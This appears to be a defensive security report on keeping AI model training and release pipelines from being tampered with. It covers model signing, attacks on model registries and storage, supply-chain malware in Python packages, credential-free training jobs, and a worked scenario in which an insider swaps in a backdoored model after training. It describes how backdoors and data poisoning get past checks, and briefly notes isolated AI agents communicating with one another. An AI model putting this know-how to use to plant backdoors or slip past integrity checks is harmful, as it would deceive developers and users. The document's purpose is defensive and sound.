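A signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. If the model learned a backdoor from poisoned data, the developer will sign a model that contains the backdoor. Google (2025) says that signing during training and verifying at every use lets users trust the model, but only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

A hijacked build job is harder to detect, because an intruder who changes what the job does without changing its identity gets a genuine certificate and signs as the developer. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the signing identity only to jobs that pass attestation. However, DDRop and Mior demonstrated forged measurements, and an attacker who can forge them would still get the identity.

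Rollback works because old signatures stay valid. If a developer finds a backdoor in version 3 of a model and replaces it with a clean version 4, an intruder can put version 3 back in the registry without forging anything. Under Kliukovkin's proposal, the verifier checks the signer, the model's name and, where available, its version, but the proposal doesn't resolve how to make sure that a model is the newest one. A stricter remedy is to write the hash of the approved manifest into the deployment settings, so that no other version will load. The developer then has to update the settings at each release and protect them from the intruder.

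Files can also change after they are checked but before the program reads them. In KServe, the downloaded model sits on a volume that other containers in the same pod can share, and restarting only the model server doesn't repeat the download step, where the check would take place. Kliukovkin's design gives the model server read-only access to that volume, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

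Conversion also breaks the chain. Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization), which changes the file's hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None of the 198 with usable files recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to reproduce the same bytes from the record.

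They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The models' pages didn't give enough detail to reproduce any file in one popular 4-bit format. Seven of the eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC-type processors after the researchers supplied a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part.

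The company that compresses a model could sign the result, but as Liu and Tsai point out, the signature would show only where the file came from. A dishonest company could sign a backdoored file. If the developer records the conversion settings and also signs the compressed file, an auditor can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Repeating the conversion won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the full-precision model.

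### Attacks on registries

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed how an outsider could take over a model by claiming its author's abandoned account name. They work at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, by the author's name and the model's name. When an author deleted their account, Hugging Face made the account name available again, so a stranger could register it and upload a different model under the same model name.

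Users might notice a deletion because their downloads stop working. They are less likely to notice if the author first transferred the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face then redirects old requests to the new address. If somebody later registers the old name, the redirection ends and the same requests fetch that person's model.

Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned author names whose models were still offered in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They uploaded models containing code that connected back to their computers, and gained access to the machines that ran the models on both services. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After their report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting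 an exact version of a model, or keeping a checked copy in storage the organisation controls.

This also matters for training, since many developers start from somebody else's model. Checking the original author's signature would expose the substitution, provided the stranger can't obtain the same identity. If a hub identifies signers by account name, whoever re-registers the name might inherit the identity too. Identifying signers by permanent account numbers would avoid the problem.

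A second attack from Unit 42 swapped the model while its owner was uploading it. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) found that Google's software for Vertex AI first copied each model to a temporary storage bucket. If the user didn't choose a bucket, the software built a name from the project's ID and region, and used any existing bucket with that name without checking who owned it. An attacker could therefore create the bucket in advance and wait for the upload.

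Once the model arrived, the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace it before Google's service read it. Hadad used a small program that started automatically on each upload and responded in about 0.8 seconds. The replacement model used Python's pickle format, which can run code when the file is loaded, so a signature check has to come first. The attack needed no access to the victim's account, but it worked only if the default bucket didn't already exist. Google completed its fixes in a version released on 15 April 2026.

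Both cases were demonstrations, but criminals also use model hubs. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2024 report of more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face and another report of accounts posing as well-known organisations. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can upload under the real organisation's name.

### Signing checkpoints during training

If a developer signs a model only at release, the signature can't reveal earlier tampering. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. It suggests signing again at publication to show that the model also went through the approved release process.

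Signing can also protect checkpoints. Pretraining may end weeks before post-training begins, and an insider could replace the stored checkpoint with a backdoored copy in the meantime. Every later signature would then cover a model descended from that copy. If the pretraining job signs each checkpoint when it saves it, including the optimizer's state, the post-training job can check the signature and reject a replacement. The same check helps when a job reloads its latest checkpoint after a crash.

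The signed folder should also record the run's name and the training step, so that a job with a record of its own progress can reject an older checkpoint whose signature is still valid.

In the ByteDance case, former colleagues allege that an intern added noise to the weights of a text encoder. A check at loading would have caught noise in the stored file, but not noise added by altered code after loading. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) cite the case as a reason to verify models before every use. They built a system that hashes weights once they are in GPU memory, which catches changes to the file up to that point but not later changes in memory.

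### Who signs models, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and it calls itself the first major model hub to do so. It signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover the time between training and release. NVIDIA's NIM software, which runs models from the catalogue, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, according to *Model Signature Verification*, but users have to check the signature themselves by downloading the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and running a separate command.

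The evidence is weaker for Kaggle, Google's data-science platform. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that OMS has been integrated into Kaggle, but then describes an experiment with a prototype that automatically signed models during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This doesn't establish that Kaggle signs its whole catalogue.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with GPG, an older system in which they manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face were signed. The main index of Python packages also had little success with optional signatures and dropped support for them in 2023, partly because users couldn't verify many of them. IBM has released Sigstore signatures for its Granite models, partly to get feedback from users.

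Enforcement lags behind signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that checking signatures when a platform downloads a model was still a manual task, and the KServe proposal was under review. The Sigstore project offers an add-on for Kubernetes, the system many companies use to manage their servers. The add-on verifies a model before a job uses it, but only if somebody has labelled the job for checking. An organisation with its own registry can reject unsigned uploads and configure its servers to load only models signed by its release job, without waiting for public hubs.

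### How long it takes

Most of the work in signing a model is hashing. Kliukovkin measured the hashing with test files the size of language models, on a cloud machine with a fairly slow disk.

| Test | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

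Hashing during the download added no measurable delay, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. A separate check afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, for the larger file, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. If an eight-GPU server sat idle for that time at $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $5. The slower check may be worth $5 for an important model, because a check during the download can't detect later changes to the disk.

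Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT-2-XL (8.6 gigabytes in their tests) took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Their GPU version was up to 269 times faster. For the common SHA-256 function, which modern CPUs have special instructions for, it was up to 52 times faster on an A100. Making the signature took about 9 milliseconds.

Hashing the 980-gigabyte checkpoint from the storage example in one sequence would take an estimated 49 minutes at the CPU speed of 26 seconds for 8.6 gigabytes, which is too slow for a checkpoint saved every hour. OMS lists a separate hash for each file, so the servers can divide the work as in that example. Requesting a Sigstore certificate and writing to the log add a network delay that doesn't grow with the size of the model. Kliukovkin had not yet measured this delay.

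## Training environments that hold no lasting credentials

Model signing fails if an attacker can log in as the release job, and other stolen logins can give access to the data, the checkpoints and the machines. Training machines tend to hold many such credentials. In *lightning*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Prabhu (2026) notes that environments running one popular training package routinely hold GPU cluster credentials, cloud access tokens, and keys for Hugging Face and the experiment tracker Weights & Biases.

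Many credentials stored in training environments work for months, and any program running under the same account as the training job can usually read them. A credential-free environment replaces them with short-lived access that the job requests when it starts.

### How a job gets access without a stored key

Suppose a job called pretrain-7 needs to read one dataset and save its checkpoints.

1. The platform starts a fresh machine from a fixed image, which contains the operating system, the training code and its packages. The developer specifies the image by its hash, so nobody can quietly substitute another.
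2. The platform gives the job a workload identity. This is a signed statement that the job is pretrain-7, which also names the service it is meant for and expires within minutes.
3. The job sends the statement to an access service. The service checks the platform's signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time, then looks up what pretrain-7 may do. It returns an access token that can read the named dataset and add files to one output folder for an hour.
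4. The job trains, renews its token when necessary, and writes its results to the output folder. It can add files there but cannot read, replace or delete any.
5. When the job ends, the platform destroys the machine and its disk.

The image contains no password or key, so somebody who copies it gains no access to the data.

After a crash, the restarted job has to load its last checkpoint, but it can't read the write-only folder where that checkpoint is stored. The developer can have a separate program verify the checkpoint's signature and copy the checkpoint into the new job's inputs. The job then doesn't need permission to read the output folder, so a thief who steals its token can't download the other checkpoints.

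### Jobs that hold no token at all

"Credential-free" usually means that no long-lived credentials are stored in files or settings. The job pretrain-7 still holds an identity statement and an access token while it runs. Malware inside the job can read the token from memory or request a new one the same way the job does.

A stricter design keeps the token out of the job. A data service on another machine holds it, fetches the approved files, checks their hashes and sends the data to the job over a private connection. A second service collects the checkpoints, chooses their file names and uploads them. The training machines can connect to these two services, and to one another to exchange gradients, but not to the internet.

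The developer also has to close some less obvious routes. Malware can send data out by hiding it in the domain names it looks up through DNS, the system that translates names into internet addresses. Cloud machines also have a metadata service, an internal address where any program on the machine can request the machine's credentials.

The metadata service can also undermine the ordinary short-lived-token design. A developer might give pretrain-7 a narrow token but leave the machine with permission to read every storage bucket. Malware would then request a token with the machine's broader permissions from the metadata service instead of using the narrow one.

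Even a job that holds no tokens has some access, because the data service answers whatever program is using the job's connection. The service should therefore offer only the files approved for that job. The service that collects checkpoints should copy them without loading them, in case one is a malicious pickle file.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. A post-training team might use it to have other models write or grade examples. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

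The attackers got in through a security scanner called Trivy. According to Akamai, a group known as TeamPCP reportedly stole a Trivy access token and used it about three weeks later, on 19 March. The group redirected 76 of the 77 version labels that other projects used to fetch Trivy's scanning tool, so those projects ran malicious code.

LiteLLM was one of the projects that used the Trivy scanner, and it hadn't pinned the scanner's version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that all the steps of LiteLLM's build process shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. Trivy needed none of these passwords but could read them all. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without using its build process.

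Reports differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the first appeared at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI also received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the shorter accounts would have the versions removed before then. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* supports the longer figure, giving "at least two hours". Counted from the first upload, PyPI's figure puts the start of the quarantine at about 13:11, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring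 LiteLLM* puts it at about 13:38. LiteLLM's notice warns anybody who installed the package up to 16:00, and a team deciding whether to replace its keys should use that wider window.

The second malicious version, 1.82.8, included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. FutureSearch discovered the malware because a bug made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

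In an ordinary training environment, this version would have collected SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud keys, database passwords and environment variables, which often contain further keys. It would also have looked for the service-account token that Kubernetes gives to jobs by default. If that token had enough permissions, the malware could have read every secret in the cluster. It also tried to start a privileged container on each machine and install a backdoor on that machine's own disk. Deleting the training job's container would not have removed the backdoor, so step 5 has to destroy the whole machine.

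In an environment with short-lived tokens, most of those files would have been missing. But FutureSearch found that the malware also queried cloud metadata services, so it could probably have obtained a live token. With pretrain-7's token, the attackers could have copied the dataset or added junk to the output folder until the token expired. Assured Intelligence (2026) reports that the security company Wiz saw the attackers use stolen secrets to explore victims' AWS accounts, in some cases within 24 hours. Many one-hour tokens, though perhaps not all, would have expired by then.

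In a token-free environment without internet access, the malware would have found no useful keys and could not have sent anything to its operators. It would still have run, and its bug might have crashed the training job. However, a team can't use LiteLLM to call outside models from such an environment. The team would have to collect examples from those models in a separate job with an internet connection and a key.

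The fixed image might have prevented the infection, because an image built the day before the attack would have contained a clean version of LiteLLM. But if the image had been built during the attack without a pinned version, it would have put the malware on every fresh machine until somebody rebuilt it. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions, so a developer could have installed one without choosing to use LiteLLM.

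### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a framework that runs the training loop for models written in PyTorch. On 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its main package, "lightning". *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave* (Plate, 2026) reports uploads at 12:45 and 12:52 UTC and a quarantine at about 15:00, so the malicious code was available for about two and a quarter hours.

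Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) gives 29 April as the disclosure date, but its timeline puts the first public warning at 13:13 on 30 April. The earlier date is probably a mistake.

Sources also disagree on the name of the affected package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists it as "pytorch-lightning", an older package that can still be installed separately. Snyk says that package was clean, and Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, also found that the attackers released new versions only of "lightning". A team checking its machines should search for "lightning", since a scanner that relies on the OSV entry might miss it.

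Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got permission to publish. The project stored a long-lived PyPI token, and Snyk thinks the attackers used it to upload the files directly, because no successful run of the official build process produced either version. Costa agrees that they probably had valid credentials but says the evidence doesn't show whether they stole a token or took over an account or a workstation. The cause was still under investigation when Lightning AI last updated its advisory on 12 May.

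Costa also compared seven packages from the same company. Only torchmetrics was published with short-lived tokens, and the attackers did not touch it. This is weak evidence for short-lived tokens, because the attackers also left alone five of the six packages published with long-lived tokens. The stolen credential may have worked for only one package.

The malware started as soon as a program imported the package. It downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run an 11-megabyte script that searched more than 90 file locations for credentials. The script then used any cloud identity it found to copy the passwords and keys that companies keep in secret stores on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, searching 17 regions of Amazon's.

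| What the malware tried | Ordinary environment | Short-lived token | Token-free job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download Bun | Succeeds | Succeeds if the job has internet access | Fails, but the malware can use a copy already in the image |
| Search files and environment variables | Finds cloud, GitHub and other keys | Finds at most the live token | Finds no keys |
| Query the metadata service | Gets the machine's credentials | Gets a live token, or broader machine credentials if the developer left them available | Fails |
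| Copy secret stores | Gets everything the stolen identity can read | Fails if the token covers only the job's data | Fails |
| Send the results out | Succeeds | Succeeds if the job has internet access | Fails |

Secret stores are the biggest danger for a developer who relies on short-lived tokens. If a one-hour token can read a secret store, malware can use the token to collect keys that last for months. The developer should therefore let a training job's identity read only the secrets the job needs.

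The malware could also misuse workload identities directly. Plate describes how, on GitHub's build machines, the malware could exchange a build job's identity for a token to publish JavaScript packages. It did not have to steal a stored password, because the platform would confirm the job's identity for any program running inside it.

The damage seems to have been limited. Microsoft said it had observed the malware on only "a small number of devices" (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*).

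### What malicious code can still do

The reports on both packages describe stolen credentials, not tampering with models. But the Lightning malware started inside the program that controls training, where a few more lines could have reversed the weight updates or inserted poisoned examples. Such tampering needs no token or internet connection, and a TEE would not prevent it. A token-free job would save the poisoned checkpoint as usual, and the collecting service would upload it.

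Expiring tokens do little against malware that stays in the job. If a run lasts 60 days, the platform keeps renewing the job's access throughout, and the malware can use every new token. The developer can make a stolen token useless elsewhere by accepting requests only from the training network, or by requiring the machine to prove that it holds a key that never leaves it. Neither measure stops malware from using the token on the machine.

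An attacker who controls the system that issues identities can create a valid identity for any job, and one who can edit the access service's rules can give a harmless-looking job permission to read or change the training data. If a careless rule lets in every job from the company's account instead of only pretrain-7, malware in a minor test job can request the same data.

In LiteLLM's second compromise of the year, the attacker used a legitimate identity without breaking the identity system. After the March attack, the project had adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that gives an approved build job a short-lived token instead of a stored one. FutureSearch had argued that this would have prevented the March attack, and it probably would have blocked the route used in that attack. But LiteLLM acknowledges that on 21 October its own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious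 version, 1.107.0.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces this attack to a file containing the master key to an internal tool, which the company accidentally exposed in May. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key, and in October an attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled LiteLLM's code repositories. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) adds that the attackers pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository.

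The short-lived publishing token therefore gave little protection, because an old key elsewhere led to control of the job that received the token. A training team could have the same problem if an engineer's long-lived login is enough to change what pretrain-7 runs. Requiring approval from a second person would help if that person's login cannot be reached from the engineer's machine.

Shared package stores can carry malware from one fresh machine to the next. Companies often keep their own copies of packages so that new machines don't have to download them from the internet. Plate warns that Python's installer may reinstall a malicious version from its local cache even after PyPI has removed it. If jobs can write to a shared cache, malware can copy itself there before the platform destroys the machine. Training jobs should have read-only access to these stores and check each package against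 an approved hash. PyPI points out that checking version numbers alone isn't enough.

Network isolation can fail as well. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, AI agents that the company meant to isolate communicated with one another. Before a long run, a developer can start a test job from the same image and have it try to reach the internet, the metadata service and other jobs' machines. This will catch configuration mistakes, though an attacker may find a route that the test didn't try.

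### A 90-day key and a one-hour token

A thief who steals a 90-day key at a random point in its life has an average of 45 days left to use it, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. The table compares what the thief could do with each, assuming both credentials give the same permissions and data moves at 1 gigabyte a second.

| What the thief does | Time or delay | Chance with the 90-day key | Chance with the one-hour token |
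|---|---|---|---|
| Upload 250 poisoned documents (about 2 MB) | Less than a second | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Copy a 980 GB checkpoint | 16 minutes | Nearly 100% | 73% |
| Copy a 10 TB dataset | 2.8 hours | 99.9% | 0%, but copies 1.8 TB on average |
| Wait four hours, then use the credential | 4 hours | 99.8% | 0% |
| Wait three weeks, then use it | 21 days | 77% | 0% |

The one-hour token protects very well against attackers who wait to use it. The TeamPCP attackers used the Trivy token about three weeks after stealing it, by which time a one-hour token would have expired. A one-hour limit would probably have helped in October too. The forum post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) says the malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and Martin reports that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after the upload. A one-hour token stolen while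 the package was available would have expired by then, although malware still running on a machine could have stolen a newer one.

Making a token's life 2,160 times shorter reduces the harm by a smaller factor, because some of the worst actions take very little time. An automated program can upload poisoned documents as soon as it obtains a token, and the documents will stay in the dataset after the token expires. Reducing the token's life from an hour to 15 minutes would barely change this risk.

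Limiting the token's permissions helps more here. Pretrain-7's token can read its dataset but not add to it, so the upload in the first row would fail no matter how much time the thief had. A thief could still use the token to copy the data, which only the token-free design would prevent.

Expiry also protects against people forgetting to revoke access. Nobody had revoked the key that LiteLLM exposed in May, or disabled the old login in the Beijing case. If these credentials had expired after an hour, or even a week, neither mistake would have caused the damage it did.

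### What it costs to run

Starting a fresh machine takes longer than restarting a program on one that is already running. The platform has to find a machine, load the image, check the GPUs and reconnect to the others. Suppose this adds ten minutes after each crash, and a run on 1,024 GPUs crashes once a day for 60 days. At $2 per GPU-hour:

One delay: 1,024 × $2 × 10/60 ≈ $341

Sixty delays: 60 × $341 ≈ $20,500

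The delays cost about 0.7% of the run's $2.9 million GPU bill, and the run finishes ten hours later. The developer could keep a spare eight-GPU server ready, but renting it for 60 days would cost about $23,000, slightly more than the delays. A spare is easier to justify if the team also needs it to replace broken hardware.

A researcher can install a package on an ordinary machine in a minute, but changing a fixed image takes longer because somebody has to update the list of package hashes, then build, test and approve a new image. If this takes 40 minutes and a researcher needs three changes in a day, they will spend two hours waiting. A sensible compromise is to allow looser rules for early experiments, provided the machines running them can't reach the main dataset, the checkpoints or the release system.

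The developer also has to decide how soon to accept new packages. PyPI recommends a "cooldown" that excludes anything published in the last few days, for example the last three. A one-day wait would have avoided both attacks described here, since PyPI quarantined each package in under three hours. Plate's company, Endor Labs, flagged the first malicious Lightning version five minutes after its release, so this protection doesn't depend entirely on other people getting infected first. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so somebody has to check for these and let them through sooner.

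A long run has to renew its tokens many times. If each of 128 servers renews a one-hour token every 30 minutes for 60 days, the total is:

60 × 48 × 128 = 368,640 renewals

If one request in 100,000 failed and the training program stopped at every failure, these failures would stop the run three or four times. Renewing each token halfway through its life avoids most of these stops, because the program still has 30 minutes to try again. An identity service outage longer than 30 minutes could stop all the servers at once. Tokens that last longer would let the run survive longer outages but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen one. In the token-free design, only the data and collecting services renew tokens, so they make far fewer requests, but a failure in either service can hold up the whole run.

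Debugging gets harder too. Engineers often investigate a crash by logging in to the machine, but here the platform has already destroyed it. The job should send its logs out as it runs, and the platform can save a copy of a failed machine's memory and disk before deleting it. That copy is also useful evidence if malware caused the failure. The copy may contain training data and a live token, so the developer has to restrict who can open it.

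When an engineer has to examine a fault while it is happening, the platform can issue a login that works for one machine and expires within hours, and it can record every command. The engineer can still alter the run, so a careful team would get a second person's approval and verify the next checkpoint by replaying some of the training steps.

Fresh machines can also make some faults, such as the frozen jobs in the ByteDance case, easier to diagnose. If a job keeps freezing after the platform moves it to different hardware, a broken machine is a much less likely cause. To make this comparison, the team has to record which physical machines and GPUs each job used, because the fresh machines will be gone.

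## The four controls tested on one training run

Suppose a company wants its own coding assistant. It rents a server with eight B300 GPUs for ten days and fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 examples. Its staff wrote some of the examples and collected the rest from public programming forums. The job saves a checkpoint once a day and crashes twice. When it finishes, the company puts the model in its registry, and its servers load it from there.

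The table shows what each control does about seven attacks on this run, assuming the company uses all four and has set them up correctly. "Prevents" means the tampering never reaches the job or the registry. "Detects" means a check fails and stops the job or the release. "Helps recovery" means the company has clean files or useful evidence after someone discovers the attack.

| Attack | Confidential computing | Immutable storage | Signed registry | Credential-free environment |
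|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages collected before approval | Nothing | Helps recovery: keeps the exact data for investigators | Helps recovery: records show which models used the data | Nothing |
| Data file changed after approval | Detects: the hash check in the TEE fails | Prevents: the job requests the locked version by its ID | Detects, but only after training: the record lists the wrong data | Prevents, if the attacker has only the job's token, which can't write to the dataset |
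| Malicious package update | Detects an unapproved update: the measurement changes | Helps recovery: keeps earlier checkpoints | Helps recovery: records list the package versions | Prevents: the job installs nothing new at launch |
| Cloud administrator alters the computation | Prevents, unless the administrator can break the TEE | Helps recovery: keeps earlier checkpoints | Nothing: the company signs the altered model | Nothing: the administrator controls the machine |
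| Insider merges harmful training code | Nothing: the approved image includes the code | Helps recovery: keeps earlier checkpoints | Helps recovery: records name the code version | Nothing: the code runs with the job's own access |
| Checkpoint swapped before a restart | Detects a forged checkpoint, but not an older genuine one | Prevents: the job requests the locked version by its ID | Detects: the signature or step number is wrong | Prevents, if the attacker has only the job's token, which can't replace files |
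| Finished model replaced in the registry | Nothing: the protection ends when the model leaves the TEE | Helps recovery: keeps a clean copy | Detects: the servers reject the file | Prevents, if the attacker has only the training job's token, which can't write to the registry |

Immutable storage helps against every attack in the table, but for five of them it helps only after someone has discovered the attack. No control helps against poisoned pages or an insider's code before that point.

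The package entries apply only if the malicious version appears after the company has approved its image. If the approved image already contains the malware, the job will run it inside the TEE.

Several entries in the same row may not be separate defences. RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights from theft, counts a security layer as independent only if it would hold after every other layer had failed. It calls for two such layers against insiders and criminal groups, four against most state operations, and eight against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. All four controls act on a changed data file, but three of them compare the file with an approved hash, version ID or record. If one engineer can edit all those approved values, an attacker who steals that engineer's login can defeat all three controls. The company should keep the values in separate places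 and require two people to sign any change.

### Where one control hands over to the next

The table also assumes that the company checks the files and the job at four points where one control takes over from another.

The training job hashes each file as it loads it into protected memory and compares the result with the approved Merkle root. An earlier check would miss later changes to the copy on the server's local disk. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies from four countries, similarly recommends verifying a signed database's certificate at every training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The certificate only shows who vouches for the database, so the job still needs to check the hashes of the files it receives.

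The job needs a token to download the encrypted data and a key to decrypt it, and it should get them from different services. The access service gives the token to the right workload identity. The key service gives the key only to a machine that passes attestation, runs up-to-date firmware and whose chips are on the company's list. A thief who steals only the token can download the files but can't read them. The job has to repeat both requests after a crash, because it may restart on a different server.

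Before loading a checkpoint, the restarted job checks who signed it, which run it belongs to, and whether its step number matches the newest locked entry. The step number check catches an older checkpoint whose signature is still valid.

**When the company signs the model.** A separate signing service should refuse to sign unless the provenance record is complete. With two crashes, the run has three stretches of training, and the service checks that:

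- the starting weights match the copy of Llama that the company approved;
- the data, code, packages, configuration and random seed match their approved values;
- an attested machine signed the record of each stretch;
- each stretch began from the checkpoint that ended the previous one;
- the hash of the final weights matches the file awaiting signature.

### An attack that needs only one missing check

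Suppose the signing service makes every check except the last. Training ends on a Friday evening, and the finished model sits in a folder until its release on Monday. An engineer who can write to that folder has already trained a backdoored copy elsewhere and swaps it in over the weekend. In this table, 8d is the invented hash of the real model and 2f is that of the backdoored one.

| Stage | Comparison | Result |
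|---|---|---|
| Loading the data | Data's root with the approved root | Match |
| Releasing the keys | Image's measurement with the approved list | Match |
| Restarting | Checkpoint's signature and step with the locked entry | Match |
| Signing | Final weights in the record (8d) with the file (2f) | Nobody compares them |
| Entering the registry | Signer with the approved signer | Match |
| Loading the model | File (2f) with the signed manifest (2f) | Match |

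The company's servers load the backdoored model. The storage lock now protects the wrong file, and anyone who doubts the model and checks its signature will find it valid. An auditor who replays the training steps will also find nothing wrong, because the engineer never altered the training.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend a further check that would catch this. Before deployment, an independent person should verify that the model matches an authorised checkpoint, and more than one person should approve the release. The verifier must use the hash from the training job's own record, because the signed manifest already contains the wrong hash.

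They also want the US government to fund exercises in which experts attack isolated copies of training systems, starting with full access and getting less in each round. This would show how much protection a developer needs before the attacks fail. The company could try something similar on a small scale by substituting the wrong file at each of the four points in a test run and checking that the run stops.

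### Bad data and bad faith

The company can still unknowingly approve poisoned forum posts or a poisoned base model. A matching hash shows that the company has the same copy of Llama as everybody else, but not that Meta trained it on clean data. The NSA advises developers to get assurances that a base model's training data contained no known compromised material. Those assurances are worth asking for, but they can't cover poison that nobody has found.

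Data screening is the main complement to these controls. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that a backdoor requires about 287,000 poisoned tokens, or 250 documents, to get past the filter. If the filter caught 99.9% of poisoned tokens, the attacker would have to plant 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the data.

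By the same arithmetic, filtering protects a small run much better. If the attacker needs 250 examples to get through and the filter catches 99%, they have to plant 25,000. That is equal to a quarter of the company's dataset, so somebody would probably notice. However, someone could sabotage the filter, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly planting known bad samples to check that it still catches them.

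People with legitimate access can also act in bad faith. If the former ByteDance intern's alleged changes had passed a careless review, a TEE would have run them. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this rule, such as a "force submit" option or direct access to the files. At its higher levels, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours to give others time to see the change. The wait would help against an attack like LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026, on 21 October, when the attackers reportedly used stolen tokens to approve their own malicious packages.

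Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Two-person review should therefore apply to executives too, preferably with approvers who don't report to each other. Two people who collude can still get harmful code through.

Model testing is the last chance to find problems that everyone has missed. Banerjee and Aarne think that behavioural tests are unlikely to uncover a backdoor, but that examining the model's internals often reveals backdoors those tests miss. They recommend doing both at every checkpoint, then monitoring and restricting the model after release because it may still be compromised.

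### What the experts recommend, and where they differ

Of the three reports, only Banerjee and Aarne's, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is mainly about tampering with models. RAND's report covers theft and explicitly excludes integrity. The NSA's report covers data and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work.

RAND focuses on theft, so some of its advice doesn't help against sabotage. A thief has to move about 140 gigabytes to steal this model's weights. At the fourth of its five security levels, RAND therefore suggests hardware that limits the data leaving the protected system each year to about 5% of the weights' size, or 7 gigabytes here. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop a saboteur, who only has to get one changed character into the training script.

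All three recommend strict access controls and integrity checks against a trusted copy or hash. NSA also recommends signing the original dataset, having whoever makes a later revision sign it, and keeping a signed, append-only record of changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, regular re-hashing, copies in separate places and signed checkpoints.

NSA and RAND differ most on confidential computing. NSA lists secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, among its general best practices. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was important, but RAND requires it only from the fourth security level up, and in mid-2024 considered it not ready for production. RAND also says the TEE must resist physical attacks. TEE.fail and DDRop have since shown that current server processors don't meet that condition.

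Banerjee and Aarne would ideally use hardware to verify a deployed model. They consider verification during training much harder, because the weights keep changing and so have no fixed hash to check against. They suggest, among other options, saving a snapshot at every step, though they expect storage to be a serious bottleneck. It clearly would be for this model. If the run took 10,000 steps and each snapshot were 980 gigabytes, storing the snapshots would cost about $206,000 a month at the Amazon prices used earlier. Recording a hash of each step and saving a checkpoint once a day is far more practical, although an auditor then has to replay more steps to check one.

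NSA suggests countering poisoned data by adding clean examples to outnumber the bad ones. Souly and colleagues reported five months later that dilution made little difference, so developers shouldn't rely on this advice. NSA also says that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should avoid it, which is sounder advice. The company in this example could follow it by dropping the forum posts. A frontier laboratory could hardly do without web data, and NSA accepts that filtering at that scale is a "best-effort endeavor."

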